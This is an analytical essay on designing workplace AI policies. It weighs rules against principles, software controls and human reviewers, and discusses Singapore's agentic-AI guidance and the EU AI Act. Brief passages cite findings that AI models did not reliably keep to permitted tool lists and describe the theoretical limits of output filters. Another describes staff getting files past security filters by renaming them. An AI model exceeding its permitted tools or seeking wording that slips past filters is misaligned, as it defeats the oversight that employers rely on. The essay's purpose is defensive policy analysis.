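The best argument for relying on professionals' judgement is that their work differs so much. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied people who did. Professionals in journalism, law and the public sector often used AI to gather and organise large sets of digital documents, but those in medicine did not necessarily do so. People in the other fields used AI to tailor communications to their readers, but lawyers chose not to. A single list of permitted uses for a hospital's doctors, lawyers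 and press officers would probably suit none of them.

However, the evidence on lawyers comes from only two interviewees. The interviews also show that personal liability and professional experience can influence judgement when people are free to choose, and one interviewee said that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. An employer that relies on judgement will get some decisions based more on embarrassment than on risk.

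The comparison with safety is weakest on expertise. A maintenance fitter may have watched the same kind of valve fail for twenty years. A surveyor may have used the current version of her AI tool for four months, and she never hears about some of its errors because the client didn't notice them either. Her expertise in buildings lets her judge whether a summary of a roof inspection makes sense, but it does not make her an expert on when the tool invents things or what its supplier does with her files. She needs someone else's rules more on those questions.

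### A required method at Gap

An experiment at Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer, offers some evidence that prescribing how people use AI can backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 194 pairs of employees into two equal groups. Everyone had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company.

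Pairs in one group could work however they liked. The other pairs had to follow a protocol: meet in an online call, discuss the plan aloud so that the software produced a transcript, and then have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the plans out of 22. Pairs without the protocol averaged 15.63 and pairs with it averaged 10.68, a large gap of 0.81 standard deviations. Only 71 of the 97 pairs with the protocol produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 without it.

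The biggest problem with the comparison is that all the free pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were nearly three times the largest found in research on time of day. Tiredness alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the afternoon session could also have had a slower network or worse-organised rooms.

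Another problem was that the grader tended to give longer documents higher marks, and the free pairs wrote 740 words on average, against 454 for the protocol pairs. Adjusting for length reduced the gap to 3.34 points. That may be too large a correction, because the protocol itself can shorten plans by making pairs spend part of their half hour setting up a call. Human graders ranked a sample of the plans in much the same order as the model, although they agreed only modestly with one another. The missing plans do not explain the result either, because the gap was still more than three points under worst-case assumptions about them.

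Of the 62 protocol pairs that finished a plan and reported how they had worked, only 22 followed the protocol, while 23 could not meet online and 17 met but used Copilot separately. Those 22 averaged 12.5, against 17.2 for the free pairs with comparable data. Failed calls therefore do not seem to explain the whole gap, though pairs that managed to follow the protocol may have differed from the rest in other ways. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they did not register their analysis plan in advance.

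The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI policies in a more basic way, because it tested a work method that prescribed how two people should spend half an hour. A policy more often forbids a use, limits the data or requires a check, and people can follow a rule such as "do not enter medical letters" without holding a meeting. Many such rules exist to prevent harm, which Farach and colleagues did not measure, and an employer may accept slower work or slightly worse documents to prevent it. The pairs without the protocol also had no principles to apply, so their better results support letting people choose how they work rather than giving them a short policy. Still, an employer that wants to require a particular way of working with AI should try it on a few teams first, as Farach and colleagues recommend.

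The same experiment gives only weak support for training. Later in each session, participants worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI. Before this task, the protocol group was trained to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", while the others learned about its features. The protocol group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perfect scores were more common in the protocol group (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose this measure after seeing that most scores were at the maximum, and more than half of the protocol group submitted nothing. The training was also meant to help people get better work out of Copilot, which is a different skill from knowing when not to use it.

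### How rules go out of date

If the surveyors' handbook bans "ChatGPT and other chatbots" for client reports, and their word processor then gains a button that summarises the open document, some staff will think the ban covers the button and others will not. A list of approved software would not help, because the word processor is already on it, so the new feature would be approved without anyone intending it. At Gap, Copilot drafted plans from a call transcript, and it is unclear whether a ban on chatbots would cover that.

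Drafters can make detailed rules last longer by describing what a tool does. "Any feature that writes, summarises or ranks" will outlast a list of product names. But Hale and colleagues found that detailed rules must generally change more often to keep pace with innovation, and that companies are less likely to comply with rules they expect to change. Employees may also be less likely to follow a policy that changes every month.

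The cost of rewriting is probably a smaller objection. On the figures in the table, the surveyors would have to write ten versions of their rule on summaries in one year before the principle became cheaper. The greater danger is that staff will follow a rule that no longer fits, or learn to ignore it, before anyone notices that it needs rewriting.

AI agents cause a deeper problem, because rules for chatbots are written for situations where a person reads an answer and then decides what to do. "Check the output before you use it" is little help when an agent has already changed a client's record. The policy also has to settle who authorised the change, which could be the employee who gave the agent its task, the manager who switched it on or the department that owns the records. People writing rules for chatbots had no reason to decide this.

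On 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched guidance by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use AI agents. An agent may be able to update a customer database or make a payment, for example (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA says organisations have traditionally assigned responsibility based on fixed workflows, which an agent's autonomy can disrupt. Responsibility can also become diffuse when several parties build, supply and run the same agent.

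IMDA recommends that organisations define the responsibilities of their own staff and outside suppliers. It also recommends that they decide when a person must approve an agent's action, especially if the action is irreversible or high-stakes, and regularly audit whether this oversight works. MDDI adds limits on an agent's autonomy and on the tools and data it can access. For the surveyors, this could mean that an agent may reschedule site visits on its own but has no access to the payroll, and that a named partner must approve every payment and deletion. The employee who gives the agent a task would be responsible for the instructions, and the partner for what she approved.

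Singapore's experience weakens the case for principles, however. Apolitical points out in *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* that the country already had a framework of broad principles from 2020 and an edition on generative AI from 2024, but neither anticipated AI that acts. The principles went out of date too, though less visibly than specific rules do. Anyone can see that a rule is old when it names a discontinued product, but "Keep people in control of AI" still sounds right after an agent has changed 300 records overnight, so nobody may think to revise it. Singapore responded with more specific guidance, which MDDI calls a "living document" and intends to refine with feedback and case studies.

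### Principles with worked cases

Without examples, people also have to guess what a principle means. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advises its instructors to mark the permitted level of AI use in a course as green (unrestricted), yellow (some restrictions) or red (prohibited). A student on a yellow course knows that there are some restrictions, but she can't tell from the colour alone whether she may ask a chatbot to shorten her essay.

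*Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) describes three workshops in which graduate design students at that university wrote their own recommendations. Two students led the workshops with no teaching staff present, and the group agreed on ten recommendations. Although the students had reason to ask for more freedom, their first recommendation was that instructors should give concrete examples of acceptable and unacceptable AI use for each assignment.

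Their other recommendations mix rules and principles, with uneven results. They asked students to check AI-generated ideas for stereotypes, which leaves much to judgement but makes clear what to look for. They wanted to replace the chat logs that many instructors demand with a summary of two or three sentences on how and why a student used AI. This would be quicker for both sides, though easier to fake. They also proposed that AI should do no more than 50% of any assignment. Two instructors could hardly agree on what counts as half of a design, so this limit would be vague in practice despite the exact figure.

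Seki and colleagues observed that writing the recommendations made the students more deliberate in their own use of AI. This is weak evidence, because it comes from about ten people on one course, and students are not employees. But it fits the advice of Hale and colleagues to involve the people who will follow a rule in evaluating and writing it, particularly professionals, who tend to resist rules from people who know their work only superficially.

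An employer can combine the two approaches by printing worked cases beside each principle. Seki and colleagues mention PolicyCraft, a tool that structures policy discussions around concrete scenarios so that people without experience writing rules can take part. The surveyors could do this on paper. These four cases illustrate their principle of treating an AI tool as a stranger unless the firm has a contract with its supplier.

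| Case | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A surveyor wants to paste a published planning decision into a free chatbot | Yes | Any stranger can already read it |
| She wants to paste in a client's survey after deleting the client's name | No | The address still identifies the client |
| Her word processor offers to summarise the same survey | Only if the firm's contract covers that feature; if unsure, she asks the office manager | The firm may have agreed to let the supplier store files but not to let its AI process them |
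| An agent from a supplier under contract offers to pay a drone operator's invoice | Only with a partner's approval | A contract about confidential data does not authorise anyone to spend the firm's money |

The reasons matter more than the answers, because staff need them to handle cases that are not in the table. A surveyor who understands why the address matters can work out that a photograph of the front door is also a problem. The invoice case falls outside the principle, which is about confidentiality, so discussing it would show the partners that they need another principle on who may act for the firm.

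Staff may copy the answer to the nearest worked case without noticing an important difference, and cases go out of date just as rules do. But replacing one case is easier than reorganising a handbook, and the firm can test whether the wording works. Diver suggested measuring whether people agree with one another about the same case, how far they agree with the rule-maker, and how long they take. He considered such measures expensive and only approximate, but they would be cheap for a small firm. If ten surveyors spend three minutes on each of six new cases, the test takes three hours of staff time.

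It is worth comparing the surveyors' answers with the partners', because a policy can be clear but wrong. If nine of the ten surveyors give the same answer and the partners wanted the opposite, training in the current wording will not help. If the surveyors split five against five, the partners probably need to add a worked case.

Regular reviews deal with the slower changes. The partners could review the cases every three months and the principles once a year, and review both sooner if a supplier adds a feature that can act without a person's approval. They should look at what staff did as well as what the policy says, since an exception that everybody makes may be better than the rule. They can also count how often staff bring each question to the office manager. A question that comes up every week is no longer rare, and the firm will have seen enough examples to write a precise rule for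 it.

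## The case for building the rules into tools and workflows

Written criteria and short principles both rely on employees remembering the policy while they are busy with other work. Supporters of technical enforcement would build the policy into the software employees use. They want the approved way of working to be the easiest, and they want the software to block a forbidden act or hold it until someone approves it.

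The housing-benefit clause, for example, forbids caseworkers to put claim data into any AI tool except the licensed assistant. On its own, the clause depends on caseworkers knowing it. If the office's computers block other chatbots and the claims system has a button for the licensed assistant, caseworkers will mostly comply even if they haven't read the clause.

### How the controls work

A caseworker first encounters the controls when she opens a tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024) recommended that organisations give staff clear guidance on using organisational accounts, develop criteria for approving software that adds AI features, and provide a contact point for uses the rules do not cover. To enforce a list of approved tools, an employer can install a cloud access security broker, a program that sits between employees and online services.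 According to *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), it can flag or block unapproved AI sites. It may be less effective at controlling the AI button in the surveyors' word processor, which was approved before the button was added.

An employee's login determines which tools and records they can use. A temporary worker who has not completed the training does not see the AI button. This control does not cover personal chatbot accounts, as *Governing Bring Your Own AI* points out, but tighter permissions leave staff with less confidential material to copy into them.

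When an employee submits a document, a filter can check it for sensitive data and then alert her, prompt her to justify the transfer, or block it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway, which sits between the company's applications and outside AI suppliers. Each use of AI has its own filter settings, because uses differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. The filter makes mistakes, partly because whether a date or number is sensitive depends on the words around it.

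Even an accurate filter can produce many false alarms. Suppose caseworkers submit 400 documents a day, of which 20 are medical letters. A filter that catches 95% of the letters and wrongly flags 5% of the other documents will stop 19 letters, miss one, and raise 19 false alarms. Half of its alerts are therefore wrong. If each false alarm takes up three minutes, the office loses almost an hour a day.

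The next option is a required field, where the claims system refuses to save a form until the caseworker enters the page on which she found the rent. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (2025) applies a similar idea to requests for data. An AI model compares each request with the organisation's written policies, then approves it, denies it or attaches conditions. The system denies by default any request that lacks the requester's identity or the relevant policy context. A required field ensures only that the caseworker enters something, and a caseworker in a hurry can type "page 1" every time.

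If she proposes to refuse the claim, the system can hold the decision until a second person signs it off, and check that this person is on the day's rota and has not worked on the claim. A log of which account did what, and when, lets the accountable owner find a breach afterwards, though it does not directly prevent one.

The table shows how far each control can answer the three questions that a policy must address.

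| Control | Whether staff may use AI | How they may use it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools and accounts | Blocks a tool, but not a forbidden task in an approved tool | Steers work towards tools under contract | Account holders only |
| Access by role | Can switch AI off for whole categories of records | Limits the data within reach | Yes; this is its main purpose |
| Data filter | Only where the type of data settles the answer | Enforces data limits, with some errors | No |
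| Required fields | Can ask for the purpose, but accepts a false answer | Prompts staff to carry out checks | Can ask for a reviewer's name |
| Second person's sign-off | The approver can refuse a use | Holds an output until someone has approved it | Keeps user and approver separate |
| Log | Can reveal a forbidden use afterwards | Shows which steps staff completed | Shows which account acted |

The controls are weakest at limiting which tasks staff use AI for. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews about AI in critical infrastructure, in which one participant described employees using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. Similarly, a caseworker who asks the licensed assistant whether a claimant seems honest is using the right tool, from the right account, with data she may enter.

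An employer could have another AI model read each request and judge its purpose. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) notes that organisations can now use plain-language policies to define fuzzy rules that nobody could enforce before. But it finds that today's tools do not suit organisations that must comply with several overlapping policies, as most large employers must.

Employers have a stronger reason to put controls in the software when they use AI agents. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that AI models did not reliably keep to an explicit list of permitted tools, but a control outside the model reduced unauthorised tool use to zero.

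### How much effort staff will spend

Every control that interrupts work burdens staff, and research on computer security suggests that they will tolerate only so much. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended on the benefits and drawbacks of compliance for themselves, and on those they perceived for the company. According to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, which describes the research, an employer has to manage a person's ability to comply like any other finite resource.

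The housing-benefit office already uses some of this budget. Comparing copied figures with the originals takes the office an hour and 40 minutes a day, and dealing with the filter's false alarms takes nearly another hour. Together, that is about 20 minutes for each of the eight caseworkers. If a caseworker will tolerate no more than that and the council adds a five-minute form, she will make up the time elsewhere. The software forces her to deal with the filter and the form, but she can skip comparing the figures, which may well be the most useful check. These numbers are invented, and 17 interviews cannot show how large anyone's budget is. Still, an employer that adds a compulsory step should look at which voluntary steps staff stop taking.

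Staff who lose patience with security rules may still care about security. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. All the participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 had turned to unofficial practices. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that it would get through. “Shadow security” is the paper's term for the measures that security-conscious staff devise when they think they cannot comply with the official ones.

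Thirteen participants mentioned people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long. One described a new team member who waited about four months. This is a serious problem for an AI policy, because sharing logins lets people bypass role-based access and means their actions are logged under the wrong name. These controls therefore depend partly on how quickly new employees get accounts.

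The same interviews support making compliance easy. Nineteen participants said they behaved securely when it took little effort or was part of some other process. One worked in a new wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because someone else might sit there the next day.

The participants were volunteers from one company who talked about passwords and files more than a decade ago. They may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. However, more recent evidence on AI points the same way. Participants in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* said that informal use continued because of delays in providing approved tools, and one expected to block a tool only after staff had a "corporate-sanctioned version". That order seems right because an employer that blocks first leaves staff with the same deadlines and no approved way to meet them.

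*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) suggests treating workarounds as signs that a system does not fit the work, rather than as simple disobedience. This is probably too generous to a caseworker who disguises a medical letter to save two minutes. But if six of the eight caseworkers disguise the same harmless form, the filter needs changing. Staff also need someone who will respond when they report such problems. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, eight participants felt the company ignored the security concerns they had reported.

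### Sign-off after AI errors

Two US federal judges changed how their offices review drafts after AI-assisted orders with errors reached the public record in 2025. In one case, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that the court published on 20 July. The judge, Henry Wingate (2025), now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

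Requiring the printed cases to be attached catches invented citations even if nobody is suspicious, because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist. A real case that does not support the argument would still get through unless someone read it.

In the other case, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research. Judge Julien Neals (2025) had banned this, but only verbally. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his multi-level review.

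Both judges said the published document was an early draft that had skipped the normal review. A more thorough review would not catch a draft that skips it. A filing system that rejected any order without the judge's recorded approval would address that failure more directly, but neither judge reported adding one. Both wrote within four months of the errors, too soon to know whether the new steps work.

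Amazon is a less clear example. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems, after a disruption in December 2025 at its cloud business, AWS. Amazon blamed the disruption on misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by AI agents.

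A better-known story about Amazon is unconfirmed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers in the retail business would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It did confirm that one outage involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that it had updated its guidance. Amazon also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code. If so, a sign-off rule limited to such code would not have applied.

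### What software cannot settle

Software can record that a reviewer had a tenancy agreement open for six minutes and then approved a refusal, but the record does not show whether she understood the agreement or whether the refusal was fair.

Blocks can also push AI use onto personal devices. A caseworker who cannot open a chatbot at her desk can photograph a tenancy agreement and upload it from her phone, leaving the employer with no control over the data and no log of its use. This is a real temptation, since *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that employees in a 2025 global survey mostly used free public tools rather than their employer's. Employers should probably reserve blocks for the most harmful acts, such as uploading medical letters, and elsewhere use warnings or ask for a justification, which at least keeps the work on systems the employer can monitor.

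Filters on what an AI system writes also face a mathematical limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assumed that an AI model could produce any finite text. They proved that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, can exist only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it, because the filter would itself provide such an algorithm. Conversely, any such algorithm could serve as the filter.

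A ban on particular phrases passes this test because a program can search any text for them. A ban on writing computer code that would ever delete a client's record fails it. Some code might delete the record only after a long calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. Every filter for such a policy misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

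In ordinary office use, a filter can be right almost every time even if there are infinitely many texts it would misjudge, and the theorem sets no minimum average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, though Amer and colleagues show that no general method can construct one for every length. The theorem also does not apply to a rule such as "be fair to claimants" until someone defines exactly which texts would break it. However, a low average error rate offers little protection against a person who deliberately looks for wording that gets through.

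The same work offers a practical way round the limit. A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The council can therefore stop the assistant from deleting records, even though it cannot perfectly identify code that would delete one. For rules about the content of text, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, and the conditions of use and kind of attacker that the rate assumes. The council might accept a filter that misses one medical letter in 20 when caseworkers upload them by accident, and require a separate test for letters that someone has disguised.

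Someone still has to choose that figure and decide what counts as a medical letter. If the council keeps the supplier's default settings, the supplier has in effect written part of the council's AI policy. Ruth Penhale, as accountable owner, should therefore approve the settings herself and include a plain-language version in the policy. A caseworker whose document is stopped by the filter can then find out which rule applies and whom to ask for an exception.

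## The case against relying on a human reviewer

Whether an organisation uses written criteria, short principles or software controls, the hardest cases go to a person. The housing-benefit office has a reviewer read the file before it refuses a claim, and the surveyors have a partner approve an agent's payments. Sceptics doubt that these reviewers will notice errors. They also think relying on a reviewer can do harm, because it makes an unreliable system look safe enough to use.

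### Green's study of 41 policies

Doubts about relying on a human reviewer are older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that employers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the first full case against oversight policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, posted in September 2021.

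Green collected 41 documents from around the world. They included laws, bills and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings on American tools that score people's risk of reoffending or of neglecting their children. He found three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Almost any human involvement satisfies it, even from someone who approves everything |
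| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and the features that the documents associate with it rarely improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

The 2021 version of Canada's directive is among the 14 that rely on discretion. The objection therefore applies even to detailed criteria if they ultimately hand the case to a reviewer.

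Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but usually to detain people whose scores favoured release. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people more likely to trust it when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. As an exception, Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

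Many of these reviewers had to judge a prediction. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a caseworker checking a copied rent figure can compare it with the tenancy agreement. Green's evidence is therefore strongest against policies under which staff review scores, rankings and forecasts, and weaker against those under which they compare an output with its source.

His second claim is that requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed system. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person had to review. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges consult a score predicting reoffending at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without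 the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was accurate enough.

### Evidence before deployment

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can automate most or all of it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

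If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency would have to test the reviewer and the algorithm together. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring the system after launch. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. One of his models is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

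A private employer has no voters, so the second stage would have to change, perhaps by having the board or a staff committee approve the riskiest uses. The first stage is easier to adapt. Before Ruth Penhale, the accountable owner at the housing-benefit office, lets the assistant summarise files for refusals, she could give her reviewers some old claims with known errors and count how many of the errors they find. Testing every use this way would take more effort than it was worth, and Green proposed his process only for high-stakes decisions.

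Research since 2021 has mostly supported Green's doubts about reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several studies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate, whatever their experience. In another, of 1,400 professionals, those overseeing AI in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. The EDPS now says that evidence must drive the design of oversight, which is close to Green's position, although its paper is non-binding advice.

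### The person nearest the failure

Reviewers who miss an error are also likely to be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can protect a machine's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The person nearest the failure takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened.

Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a blog post based on a newspaper column, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed. The law can contribute to the problem. According to a 2016 Slate article, software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but US regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout.

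In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone, so she shares the blame. But investigators also found that Uber's design had not done enough to make sure she was watching the road. If Uber had only replaced her, the next driver would have had the same monotonous job and the same temptation to look away.

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief decided to use such a system.

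Oregon's review form could put an office worker in the same position. Suppose a reviewer has six hours to check 90 claims, or four minutes each, and misses a date on page 11 of a tenancy agreement. The file has her signature on it but does not name the manager who set the time limit. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the root causes of such a failure, including the review tools, the number of alerts and the procedures. A policy can require this by making the accountable owner record the reviewer's workload and what her screen showed before anyone considers discipline.

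A few famous accidents cannot show how often the wrong party is blamed. Elish's idea also leaves open whether reviewers are more careful when they expect to be blamed, which would take experiments to find out.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions that it thinks lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. The first two in the table are about the technology, the next seven are about how people and systems interact, and the last three are about how people behave.

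| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | Real cases include some that its designers never foresaw |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way of passing them on |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A suggestion affects which options people consider |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | She may accept the output mainly because the system produced it |
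| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of an override or feel unqualified to disagree |
| People and machines work better together | The combination can be slow, biased and inflexible |
| Reviewers have the means to override | They may lack time, information or usable controls |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
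| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Errors can be subtle, and managers may test less because they expect reviewers to catch them |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Reviewers are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching |
| Reviewers intend to protect the people affected | Their targets may reward speed or profit |

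Reviewers may lack the authority to change a system. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements. These were outside experts rather than staff checking individual grades, so the case is weak evidence about reviewers who are afraid to disagree with a computer. It does show that an organisation can have many people examining a system without any of them having the power to change it.

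Poland's employment offices are a closer match for most workplaces. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The screens they used made it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

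The EDPS uses Poland as an example of reviewers lacking the means to override a system, but a better override button would not have helped an adviser whose manager had forbidden her to press it. The housing-benefit clause addresses this by letting the reviewer override "without asking permission". The council would still need to make sure that the reviewer's supervisor doesn't count overrides against her at appraisal.

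Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the last assumption. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices without adequate human review. Staff could question the notices, but management set volume targets. Many employees processed notices without checking them properly, and telling these employees about automation bias would probably have changed little.

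The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how common these problems are. Several did not involve AI in the modern sense. The list is most useful to the person writing the policy, who can ask what would make each assumption true in her office.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

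Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

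Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Poland, the job advisers' workloads and their managers' bans on overrides would have been hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

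The amendment did not change the wording of either article, but it affects how widely they will apply. A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. A separate duty on staff knowledge of AI is now weaker, because employers must support the development of that knowledge but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

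Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 mentions the bias but binds only providers, who control the screen and the instructions. Deployers control workload, training and the working environment, which also affect whether people rely too much on a system, yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias. A provider could display a warning on every page while a deployer gives each reviewer 90 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together and require deployers to act on the causes they control, but the text does not settle whether deployers have this duty.

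Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to make people "aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. Sometimes people even disagree about whether the decision was wrong. Suppose a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the figure is 75%, but the employer may look at the candidates and consider the result fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions.

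They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. They also warn against overcorrection, because a reviewer whom the provider has trained to distrust the system may reject good recommendations and harm the people whose applications she turns down.

Assigning a reviewer may not satisfy data protection law either. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has looked at how far a lender relies on an automated credit score, as well as at who formally makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with both articles of the AI Act and still make an automated decision.

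### Keeping someone who can stop an error

Green says that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". If the housing-benefit office let the assistant refuse claims by itself, the claimant would be the first person who could notice a mistake. She would then have to appeal, and Green's criticism of appeals is that they come after the harm, can be slow, and require knowledge or means that many people lack. A claimant who loses her benefit may miss her rent before an appeals officer reads the file.

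The EDPS likewise wants to repair oversight rather than abolish it. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter checks where it is low. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper says it is useful to companies too.

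Even under good conditions, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims. If the reviewer catches 20 of them but wrongly overturns 10 correct results, 40 errors remain. If she wrongly overturns 30, there are 60, more than if nobody had reviewed the claims. If the supplier then improves the assistant until it makes only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, a reviewer who still catches 40% of them will find four. She then reduces the total only if she wrongly overturns no more than three of the 990 correct results. Bainbridge's point therefore becomes more pressing as AI systems improve.

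Some errors are more serious than others, and a count of errors doesn't reflect that. If the reviewer can only stop refusals, a wrong override costs the council some money, while a correct one may keep someone housed. The council might reasonably keep her even if she slightly increased the total number of errors.

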